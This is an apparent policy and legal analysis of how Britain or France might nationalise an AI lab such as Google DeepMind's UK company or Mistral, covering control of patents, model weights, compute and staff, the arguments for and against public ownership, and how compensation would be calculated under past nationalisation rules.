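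A share transfer therefore gives a state its best chance of controlling foreign assets. If DeepMind Technologies owned an American patent, its new directors could keep it or assign it to another state company, and neither step would require a British Act to have effect in the United States. With a property transfer, the state would have to ask the American patent office, and perhaps a court, to recognise a transfer made without the old owner's consent. Ministers could order the old company to sign the papers, as the banking Act of 2008 allowed, but only if that company owned the patent, rather than Google in California. A property transfer suited ministers at Scunthorpe because the furnaces were in England, but it would be riskier for a business with valuable rights in several countries.

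Even a state that takes a company's shares may not gain control of its assets abroad. When a foreign state has confiscated a company, German courts have sometimes held that the company still exists outside that state and belongs to its former owners, who therefore kept its assets in Germany. American courts have done something similar with trade marks. Both were reacting mainly to takings without compensation.

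The state's access to data depends more on its power over people than on any rule about where a file is. A British court can order a company in London to produce a copy from a server in Oregon, if the company has access to it. The court has much less power over the company's American parent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its ordinary statutory powers to make KBR, an American engineering company with no business of its own in Britain, hand over documents held abroad. Investigators had served their demand on a KBR executive who was in London for a meeting about the company's British subsidiary.

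The court reached that result because the statute did not clearly apply to foreign companies' documents abroad. Parliament could pass a nationalisation Act that expressly covered model weights on Google's American servers, and British judges would have to apply it. If Google refused to comply, it might face fines or lose property in Britain. But American courts would be unlikely to make it hand over the weights, and the US government could forbid it to send them.

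## What a taking of Google DeepMind or Mistral would capture

DeepMind Technologies, Google DeepMind's main British company, owns little of what makes the lab valuable. A British government would also have to take property from other Alphabet companies, much of which is in the United States. Mistral would be easier to take because it has no parent company, but it has already published many of its models.

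### Defining an AI developer

The steel Act of 2026 covers any business that includes making or processing steel. If Parliament copied it for AI, the new Act might cover any business that includes developing AI models. That would cover Google and DeepMind Technologies, but also a bank that trains its own fraud detector. Drafters could exclude the bank by setting a minimum amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

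A compute threshold could also exclude DeepMind Technologies. The company sells research to the rest of Alphabet, and other Alphabet companies own the computers. If Google LLC is legally the company that trained the Gemini models, a law about companies that "have trained" large models would not cover the British company. The definition would therefore need to include companies that do a substantial part of the research for such a model.

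The peers who wanted the steel Act to cover only businesses "predominantly" in steel ran into a similar difficulty. According to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, the minister asked whether to measure this by turnover, assets, employees, production or profit, and warned that companies could reorganise themselves to avoid the test. DeepMind Technologies would count as predominantly an AI business by turnover, all of which comes from AI research, but it has no employees. Alphabet could also avoid the test by moving the research contracts to a sister company that mostly did something else.

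The most useful power for ministers would be one to take assets from other companies in the same group. Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), the Welsh minister Adam Price's explanation of the steel Bill, describes a power to take shares or property from a "connected person", such as a group company that owns key assets the steelmaker uses. Ministers can use it only when or after they take the steelmaker, and only if they think it necessary in the public interest. A similar power in an AI Act could let ministers take shares or property from the Alphabet companies that employ DeepMind's researchers and own data centres in Britain.

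| Asset | Taking only DeepMind Technologies' shares | Also taking property from other Alphabet companies |
|---|---|---|
| London offices | Probably not | Yes |
| Staff | None | Employment contracts, unless staff object |
| Patents | Those in its name, and its part of joint ones | Other British patents |
| Weights and code | Any copies the company holds | Other copies in Britain |
| Compute | Almost none | Google's British data centres |
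| Research income | Existing contracts with Alphabet | Nothing more |

### The company and its intellectual property

DeepMind Technologies has a single share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. Ministers could take it overnight and appoint new directors. According to DeepMind's accounts, the company had assets of £687 million at the end of 2024. Of this, other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million and the British government owed it £212 million in tax. The state would therefore acquire a debt that it owed itself and a much larger one that it would have to collect from Alphabet.

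The company's income would depend just as much on Alphabet. The steel Bill lets ministers stop other parties from ending contracts because of a transfer, but the same rule in an Act for AI labs would not make Alphabet order more research once the existing contracts ran out. Google LLC has also promised in writing to support the company financially for at least a year at a time, and it would be very unlikely to renew that promise if the state owned the company.

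Google DeepMind's researchers work in leased offices, and the tenant is probably another Alphabet company. Accounting rules normally require a tenant to list a long lease as an asset, and the company's accounts list none. Ministers could take the leases under the power over connected companies, though offices are easy to replace.

Ownership of the intellectual property is harder to establish. DeepMind Technologies works for other Alphabet companies under service agreements, for a fee that includes a profit margin. A customer that pays for research in this way often owns the results. The only intangible asset in the accounts is £1.2 million of goodwill, but the company records its research as an expense, so any results it owned would not appear as assets.

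Some intellectual property left DeepMind Technologies in 2019. In its accounts for that year, the company disclosed that it had "distributed intellectual property assets which had a nil book value" to another group company on 31 October. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* linked this to Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business, but the disclosure it quoted was not limited to health. The transfer may have been part of a wider reorganisation, since DeepMind Holdings replaced Alphabet as the company's registered controller on 4 November, according to Companies House.

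The British company still owns patents. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a patent listing, names it as the only owner of an application published in April 2026 on using one model to write training data for another that predicts the properties of molecules. But it lists an application published that June, on dividing up machine learning models automatically, as jointly owned by DeepMind Technologies and an American company, GDM Holding LLC. Under the Patents Act 1977, the state could use a jointly owned method in its own lab but would normally need the other owner's consent to license it to a British start-up. Google LLC owns the American trade mark "DEEPMIND", according to Gleanmark's *DEEPMIND Trademark*, so a nationalised lab might have to use another name in the United States.

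Google has not published which company owns the Gemini weights. Researchers in London presumably reach them through Google's network, and Google could cut off that access within minutes of hearing about a transfer. Ministers took British Steel outside working hours, but they did not have to worry that someone abroad would cut off their access to the furnaces. The steel Bill lets a court make orders about "detrimental transactions" by the company. A similar rule might catch a sale of the weights to a sister company, but it probably would not catch an engineer in California revoking the London office's access.

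If ministers obtained a copy of the weights, they could run the model on other machines, but Google would still have its own copy and could go on improving it. The government could compete with Gemini but would not control it, and the government's copy would soon be out of date unless the government could train a successor.

### Making Google supply compute

DeepMind Technologies has almost no computers. Its IT equipment cost £709,000 and is now valued at zero in the company's accounts. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating for its offices. That is an average of less than one megawatt, whereas a large AI data centre can use more than a hundred.

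Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025. Under a connected-persons power, ministers could take the building, its electricity connection and any chips inside. But Google trains its models mainly on TPUs, chips it designs itself, and manages them with its own software. State engineers would need either Google's help or a long time to learn to use the machines well.

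Ministers would therefore want a continuity obligation requiring Alphabet to keep supplying whatever the business needed to operate effectively. According to Senedd Cymru, the steel Bill also lets ministers guarantee that the supplier will be paid.

Google might answer that it had never supplied DeepMind Technologies with much compute. The company's administration expenses in 2024 were £1,114 million, of which staff and related costs made up £1,012 million. That leaves about £102 million for everything else, which seems very little for a lab that trains some of the world's most capable models, so another Alphabet company probably pays for the training runs. Google could then argue that DeepMind Technologies is effectively a research contractor and does not need a supercomputer. To defeat that argument, an AI Act would have to extend the obligation to any compute the company's researchers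 had used, whoever paid for it.

The price of TPU access would be easier to settle, because Google already rents TPUs to outside customers. But training a leading model at Google's rental rates could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and the state would also have to pay salaries.

Enforcement would be the hardest part. Ministers can enforce the steel Bill's continuity obligations like a contract, but their regulations on enforcement cannot impose a penalty or create a criminal offence. Ministers would have to go to court, where a judge could award damages or order Google to comply. Judges are reluctant to order a company to carry on a complicated business. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make Safeway reopen a loss-making supermarket in Sheffield, although its lease required it to stay open. One reason was that the courts might have had to keep ruling on whether Safeway was running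 the shop properly. A court would find it much harder to supervise a training run that Google did not want to support.

Parliament could tell judges to grant such orders anyway. Google might well keep an existing model running at Waltham Cross for some months to protect its British property. The obligation would be a far less reliable way to make Google train a new model on machines in the United States.

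The government's present agreement with Google would not help either. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) uses the name "Google DeepMind" for Google LLC, the US company. DeepMind Technologies is not a party to it, so taking that company would not give the state any rights under the memorandum. The memorandum is also voluntary and not legally binding, so Google could stop cooperating as soon as ministers announced a bill.

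### Staff and the ban on forced labour

DeepMind Technologies' directors list the company's dependence on other Alphabet companies for talent among its main risks. To take over the researchers' employment contracts, ministers would have to identify which companies employ the researchers and use a property transfer. Discussing British Steel, Peter Ware of the law firm Browne Jacobson said that a nationalisation Act has to deal with pensions and give transferred employees protection equivalent to that under the ordinary rules on business transfers. The steel Bill allows regulations to treat employment as continuing with the new owner.

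The ordinary rules might cover DeepMind's researchers too. In the Netherlands, one Heineken company employed the brewer's staff and permanently assigned some of them to a second Heineken company, which ran the catering. Heineken then outsourced the catering to a contractor, Albron. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the assigned workers could transfer with the catering business even though the company that ran it was not their formal employer. A British tribunal might still follow that reasoning, but settling the point in the Act would be safer.

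Researchers who did transfer could still resign. Under British employment law, a court cannot order an employee to work. Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour, with exceptions that include military service and work required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. Parliament could perhaps rely on the emergency exception to make engineers spend a few days helping to shut down a dangerous system. It would have a much weaker case for making them spend a year training the next Gemini.

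Contracts can delay a researcher's move to a rival. In 1852 an English court stopped the opera singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival London theatre because she had promised to sing only for one manager, but it would not order her to sing for him. Similarly, a judge may enforce a non-compete clause to keep a researcher away from a competitor for a reasonable period, usually months, but the lab gets no work from the researcher during that time. Former employees must also keep trade secrets, though they can use their general skill and experience anywhere.

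The state would have to compete for these people with Google, which could offer them Alphabet shares, familiar colleagues and far more compute. City A.M. cites a 2020 estimate that DeepMind spent about £478,000 per employee, including pensions and travel, which would be hard to match with normal public-sector pay. Many of Power Jets' engineers left in 1946 after the government took away their design work, and they had fewer well-paid alternatives than AI researchers do now.

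### Mistral under a French law

The French parliament could pass a statute transferring all of Mistral's shares to the state. The company would keep its staff, contracts and intellectual property, and it has no foreign parent that could shut it out of its own network. France would therefore get much more of a working lab than Britain would get by taking DeepMind Technologies.

However, anyone can already download many of Mistral's models. The company released its first, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model without payment, and released the much bigger Mistral Large 3 on the same terms in December 2025. Mistral cannot simply withdraw that permission, and neither could a state that took its shares. French ministries can already use these models for free, and nationalisation would not let the government recall copies held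 by a foreign army or a criminal.

The state would gain what Mistral has not published: the weights of models it only rents out, its training data and methods, and versions adapted for particular customers. The government would also decide what to release next. If it kept new models secret to give French industry or the armed forces an advantage, Mistral could lose developers who chose it for its openness. Continuing to publish them would mean that French taxpayers were paying for models that competitors everywhere could use.

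Mistral is also adding compute of its own. It is building up a data centre south of Paris, and in February 2026 it said it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden. A French statute could stop lenders and landlords from ending contracts governed by French law because of the takeover, but a Swedish court might not apply that statute to a Swedish lease. The state would own the chips Mistral had already bought, but it would depend on NVIDIA for more, having just taken NVIDIA's shares in Mistral.

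French employment law would not keep the researchers at Mistral for long. Mistral would still employ them, so their contracts would continue, but they could resign and leave after a notice period, often three months for engineers. French courts enforce a non-compete clause only if the employer pays the former employee while it lasts. Compensation for the taking could make researchers who owned shares more likely to leave, because they would receive cash and lose a financial reason to stay.

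The French government has some power to make people work in an emergency. During a refinery strike in October 2022, prefects, who represent the state in each department, ordered some workers back to fuel depots. A 2023 law also lets the cabinet requisition people, companies, goods and services when something threatens activities essential to the life of the nation. The government could use that law to keep a Mistral system running in hospitals without owning the company. It must still respect Article 4 of the Convention, so it could not use an emergency order to keep a research team together.

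### The case for public ownership

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued in *The Business Times* in May 2026 that parts of the AI industry should be nationalised because AI may be a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Street lighting is a standard example.

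Model weights fit the first half of that definition because copying them costs almost nothing, although every use of the model takes chips and electricity. They don't fit the second half while a lab keeps them secret. Mistral, a private company, has published weights that come close to meeting both. The public-good argument therefore supports paying for open models more clearly than it supports owning the lab that makes them.

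Another argument is that AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares it to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to oligarchs controlling it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. Ackerman is writing about the United States, where the government could reach the leading companies' headquarters, staff and many of their data centres. Britain would not gain the same reach over Google by taking DeepMind Technologies.

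A state-owned lab could delay a risky model without answering to investors. This is an advantage because a private lab that delays may lose customers to a competitor that does not. But the government that owned the lab might feel pressure to keep up with rival states, and it would also gain a powerful tool for surveillance. The nearest a state has come to compelling an AI lab was in February 2026, when the American defence department threatened to use emergency production powers to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

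Public ownership could also give taxpayers a share of the profits and protect a country from losing access to models it depends on. Hogarth's 2018 essay was mainly about the risk of losing access. That risk is a stronger reason for France to keep Mistral in European hands than for Britain to take DeepMind's UK company, because Mistral could operate without a foreign parent.

### The case against it

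In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) replied to Baig and Annett that nationalisation is too blunt and that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. He also wants governments to set up sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can test new tools. If the state owned a lab, ministers would have to regulate a business they had funded and wanted to succeed. They might be slow to block its model releases, or might disadvantage its private competitors.

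Britain has some experience of separating ownership from regulation. Sellafield Ltd, which runs the country's main nuclear waste site, belongs to a public body, but the independent nuclear regulator prosecuted it over cyber security failings, and a court fined the company £332,500 in October 2024. The case shows that a public regulator can act against a state-owned company. However, the failings had lasted about four years, which is less reassuring about public ownership itself.

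Speed and money are more practical objections. A state-owned lab would have to request large sums before it knew whether a training run would work, and it would compete for them with hospitals and schools. Private investors can also lose patience, but different investors can back different approaches at once. A government that had bought one lab would find it politically difficult to admit that another had better ideas.

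A government could avoid some of these problems by building a public lab and buying compute for it. It would have to recruit researchers, but they would have chosen to work for the state, and no former owner would be trying to win them back. Building a lab would take longer than nationalising one and would not give ministers an existing model on the first day, though nationalising Google DeepMind might not either.

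### Stakes, funds and agreements

Most current British proposals would have the state own only part of a company. *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October that a parliamentary committee had accused UKRI, the public body that funds research, of failing to give taxpayers value for money. Grants usually leave the public with no shares if the company becomes valuable, so it is reasonable to ask for some in return. But a promising company may turn down the money, or officials may favour safe businesses to protect their returns.

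A small stake also gives the state little control. If the government had owned a tenth of DeepMind in 2014, it would have received about £40 million when Google bought the company for £400 million. It could not have stopped the sale unless it had negotiated a veto. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) reports, based on freedom of information disclosures, that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned. Those companies may still employ people and do research in Britain, but supporting them does not address Hogarth's worry about foreign control.

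In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) focuses more on sharing the proceeds. He proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth from them. A fund can invest in many businesses, so the public's return does not have to depend on one lab's success. But managers of a fund designed to earn dividends have a reason to want AI companies to grow quickly, which could conflict with a government's wish to slow down dangerous work.

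A special share would suit a government that cared more about control than income. In France, Bpifrance could negotiate vetoes like those a special share carries with Mistral's other shareholders. In Britain, a special share in DeepMind Technologies would achieve little, because Alphabet makes most of the important decisions elsewhere in the group. For the share to be effective, Google would have to accept limits on the parent company's conduct. It has been unwilling to do that even for DeepMind's founders, who spent years seeking more legal independence for the lab before the talks reportedly ended without success in 2021.

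The British government has instead relied on cooperation for access that taking DeepMind Technologies would not guarantee. In the memorandum of December 2025, Google agreed to give the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, priority technical access to its most advanced models. It also agreed to share information on the models' capabilities and emerging security risks. British scientists were to get priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

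The memorandum is still a weak form of control. It lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and gives DSIT no way to make Google delay a model that fails a test. Ministers can get enforceable commitments by buying services under contract. In September 2025, for example, the Ministry of Defence agreed to pay Google Cloud £400 million for a system isolated from the public internet. A contract like this can fix the level of service and require Google to supply it for a set period, and a court can award damages if Google breaks the contract.

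France has taken a similar approach with Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The ministry can use the models for defence while private investors continue to pay for most of the research. The agreement gives the ministry no say over who owns Mistral, so the French government would still need its investment-screening powers, or a veto agreed with the shareholders, to stop an American company from buying it.

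## What compensation for an AI lab would come to

The compensation rules used in earlier nationalisations could give very different amounts for a hypothetical AI lab that is listed on a stock exchange, has grown very fast, loses money and has never paid a dividend.

| The invented lab | € billion |
|---|---|
| Market value just before the state announces the taking | 20 |
| Best monthly average in a six-month period ending nine months before the taking | 18 |
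| Average in a six-month period ending eighteen months before the taking | 8 |
| Average over three years ending a year before the taking | 6 |
| Net assets in its accounts | 3 |
| Average yearly loss | 1 |

To apply the Northern Rock rule, suppose also that the lab has €9 billion of assets, mostly chips, and owes €4 billion to the state and €2 billion to other lenders. If it had to sell the chips quickly, it would get only half their book value.

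| Rule | Calculation, in € billion | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| First French formula, losses count as negative | 50% × 6 + 25% × 3 − 25% × (10 × 1) | €1.25bn |
| First French formula, losses count as zero | 50% × 6 + 25% × 3 + 25% × 0 | €3.75bn |
| Revised French formula | 114% × (18 + 0) | €20.5bn |
| British rule of 1977 | Average in the earlier six-month period | €8bn |
| Investment treaties | Market value before the announcement | €20bn |
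| Northern Rock assumptions | Sell 8 of assets to repay the state 4, leaving 1 of assets against 2 of debt | Nothing |

### Losses and missing assets

The first French formula has two results because the bill did not specify how to treat a loss. The Sénat's text of 1981 defines average profit as a third of the profits made over three years. The same article states that retained earnings can be negative when calculating net assets, so an owner could argue that the drafters would have said the same about profits if they had meant losses to count. The government could answer that a three-year average includes the bad years. Nobody had to settle the point, because every company in the tables compiled by Dailly and colleagues had a positive average and the law never took effect.

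If losses count as negative profits, each extra €1 billion of average yearly loss cuts the price by €2.5 billion. The hypothetical lab's owners would receive nothing once the average loss reached €1.5 billion. This is a poor way to value an AI lab, because much of the loss comes from training models, which investors fund in the hope of owning something worth more than they spent.

Most AI labs are not listed, and the first French law valued unlisted banks on net assets and profit alone. That method would give the lab's owners €1.5 billion if losses counted as zero. If losses counted as negative, the result would be minus €3.5 billion, and the owners would presumably receive nothing.

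Net assets are also a poor guide, because they may leave out the weights of the lab's best model. The French senators faced a milder version of this problem with Banque Worms, whose consolidated net assets were 314 francs a share without the value of its established business and 406 francs with it.

### The reference date

The British rule gives €8 billion and the treaty standard €20 billion mainly because they use different valuation dates. An earlier valuation date costs the owner little if a company's value is stable, but this lab's value has more than doubled in eighteen months. The 1977 Act was less generous to owners than this example, because it used prices from more than three years before the takings.

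The revised French formula comes close to the market value here partly by luck. Its 14 per cent uplift was for a year's inflation, not a company's growth. If the lab's value had risen to €40 billion after the reference period, the state would still have paid €20.5 billion. If it had fallen to €5 billion because a rival released a better model for free, the state would have paid about four times what the lab was worth.

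A government can reduce this risk by valuing the lab at a recent date, but a recent price may already reflect the threat of nationalisation. Suppose the lab is worth €30 billion until ministers propose strict licensing for large training runs, which cuts its value to €20 billion. Rumours of nationalisation then cut it to €15 billion. Under the French constitutional standard and most investment treaties, compensation would include the €5 billion lost to the rumours. It would not normally include the €10 billion lost to the licensing proposal, unless the owner could show that ministers had made the proposal to take the lab cheaply.

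The two effects are hard to separate in practice. One method is to compare the company with similar ones abroad. Dailly and colleagues noted that chemical companies' shares recovered elsewhere in Europe after March 1981 but kept falling in France, where investors expected nationalisation. A valuer could similarly compare a European lab with American ones, although the American labs may have more compute and different customers.

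The threat of nationalisation can also damage the business itself. The senators feared that customers had withdrawn deposits from the unlisted French banks after the government announced its plans, and that this would lower the valuation at the end of 1981. An AI lab might lose researchers in the same way. To ignore the threat properly, the valuer would have to price the lab as if those researchers had stayed, even though the state would not get them.

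### What Mistral's latest price shows

Mistral's recent funding rounds provide figures for testing these rules. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Stanciuc. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts the valuation after the September 2026 round at €21.3 billion.

The shares that existed before the round were worth €18.3 billion, 56 per cent more than a year earlier. The full valuation rose by 82 per cent, but it includes the €3 billion that investors had just put in. Valuations of Mistral from the day before the round closed and the day after would therefore differ by €3 billion, and both could be right.

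An unlisted company also has no new market price between funding rounds. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in June 2026 that Mistral was discussing raising about €3 billion. If the French government had nationalised the company that summer, it could have argued for the last completed price of €11.7 billion, and the investors could have argued for the €20 billion under discussion. The investors would have had the better case, since the round later closed above that valuation, but nobody could be sure in June that it would.

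If France took Mistral on 1 January 2027 under the revised formula of 1982, with every date moved forward by 45 years, the reference period would run from October 2025 to March 2026. The latest share price in that period was still the one from September 2025. The formula in the Sénat's text applies the old price to all shares existing at the end of the year before the taking, including new ones. If Mistral issued no other shares, total compensation would be about €15.5 billion. Less than four months after paying €3 billion in September 2026, investors would get back about €2.2 billion.

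The 1977 British rule would be far harsher. With the same gap between valuation and taking, the reference period would fall in mid-2023, when press reports put Mistral's value at about €240 million. That is roughly 1 per cent of its current valuation and much less than the €4.7 billion it has raised in its last two rounds.

The Northern Rock assumptions would make little difference to Mistral. If a valuer removed the public investors' money and the shares it bought, each remaining share would be worth about the same as before. A lab that relied on state loans could also avoid the invented lab's result if private investors were willing to replace the loans.

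### Why the headline price may be wrong

Journalists usually calculate a start-up's valuation by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares. But the newest shares often carry rights that older ones lack, such as the right of their holders to be repaid first if someone buys the company. The economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied 135 American start-ups valued at more than $1 billion and estimated that valuations calculated this way were on average 48 per cent above fair value.

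Mistral has not published the terms of its shares. If investors in the imaginary lab had put in €5 billion and had the right to be repaid first, they would take all of the €1.25 billion or €3.75 billion that the first French formula pays, and the founders and staff would get nothing for their shares. A nationalisation law could override the investors' right and pay every share equally, but the investors would complain.

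The headline valuation could also be too low, because investors in a funding round buy small stakes that don't give them control. Adding the 34 per cent premium for control that the shipbuilding owners claimed in *Lithgow* would raise the imaginary lab's price from €20 billion to €26.8 billion.

A valuer with no recent price could estimate the lab's future income instead. Suppose the lab has a one in four chance of being worth €160 billion in five years, and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value in five years is €40 billion, and an investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year would pay about €20 billion for that today. Two honest experts could easily disagree by €4 billion, because either lowering the chance of success to one in five or raising the return to 20 per cent would alone reduce the price to about €16 billion.

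When a buyer and seller cannot agree on the price of a company, the buyer sometimes pays part of it later, if the business does well. A state could do the same, but it would control the lab in the meantime and might have priorities other than profit. In France, late payment would also conflict with the constitutional rule that compensation must be paid before the state takes the property.

### Pricing a subsidiary

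Google DeepMind has no market price because investors can only buy shares in Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. Alphabet's accounts do not report the lab separately either. They record the cost of developing general AI models at group level, while the income those models help to earn appears under search, advertising and cloud services. DeepMind's only sale price dates from 2014, when Google bought it, years before Gemini existed.

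An estimate based on the British company's accounts would be unreliable, because it depends on how much other Alphabet companies pay for its research. In 2024 DeepMind Technologies' turnover exceeded its administration expenses by about £211 million, or about £158 million after tax at 25 per cent. Ten times that is roughly £1.6 billion. If the other Alphabet companies had paid a tenth less for the same research, the same calculation would give about £600 million.

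Another method is to compare the lab with companies that have a market price. A rule quoted in the Conseil d'État's 1986 ruling required the French commission that valued unlisted banks in 1982 to do this. Dailly and colleagues showed how little the listed banks had in common. The bill priced Crédit Lyonnais at 0.39 times its net assets and Société marseillaise de crédit at 2.6 times. An unlisted bank with net assets of 200 francs a share could therefore have been worth 78 francs or 520 francs, depending on which of the two it resembled. AI labs are fewer and differ even more, since some rent all their compute and others belong to companies that make their own chips.

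The amount of compensation also depends on whose position the valuer considers. The Conseil constitutionnel said in 1982 that owners should be compensated for the loss they suffer. If the British government only took a copy of the Gemini weights, and Google rehired many of the researchers, Google's loss might be small. If the government also published the weights, Google's customers could run the model without paying Google. Google's loss would then be much larger, and the government might owe more for publishing the weights than for acquiring them.

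### Which results would survive in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights would almost certainly accept either €20 billion or €20.5 billion as compensation for the imaginary lab. The lab's owners might still want a premium for control, but the court refused one to the shipbuilders in *Lithgow*.

The outcome of a challenge to the €8 billion payment is harder to predict. The payment is 40 per cent of the market value, and in *Lithgow* the court accepted payments between 14 and 58 per cent of what the owners said their companies were worth. But those were owners' estimates, mostly for unlisted companies, whereas the lab has a market price that a government could not easily dismiss. If the state took only one lab, the owner would probably win by relying on *Scordino*, but a government that nationalised every large lab under the same formula would have a reasonable chance of winning.

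The first French formula would be very hard to defend before the European Court of Human Rights, even if losses counted as zero. The owner would receive less than a fifth of the lab's market value, and the government would have to explain why spending on research should reduce the lab's price. The owner of a lab in France should not need to take the case to that court, because the Constitutional Council has already rejected the formula.

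A decision to pay nothing would survive a legal challenge only if the lab had depended on public money that no private investor would replace, in which case the government could rely on *Grainger*. If investors had been ready to refinance the lab, the valuer would be assuming a collapse that was not going to happen, and the court's reason for accepting the Northern Rock terms would not apply.

Even an owner who won might not recover the full difference. An owner who received €8 billion for a €20 billion lab would be €12 billion short, more than six times the court's record award of €1.87 billion to Yukos shareholders. Investment arbitrators made a much larger award in the same month, July 2014, when a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to Yukos's former majority shareholders under the Energy Charter Treaty. A government considering a low price would therefore need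 to know which of the lab's investors could go to arbitration under a treaty.
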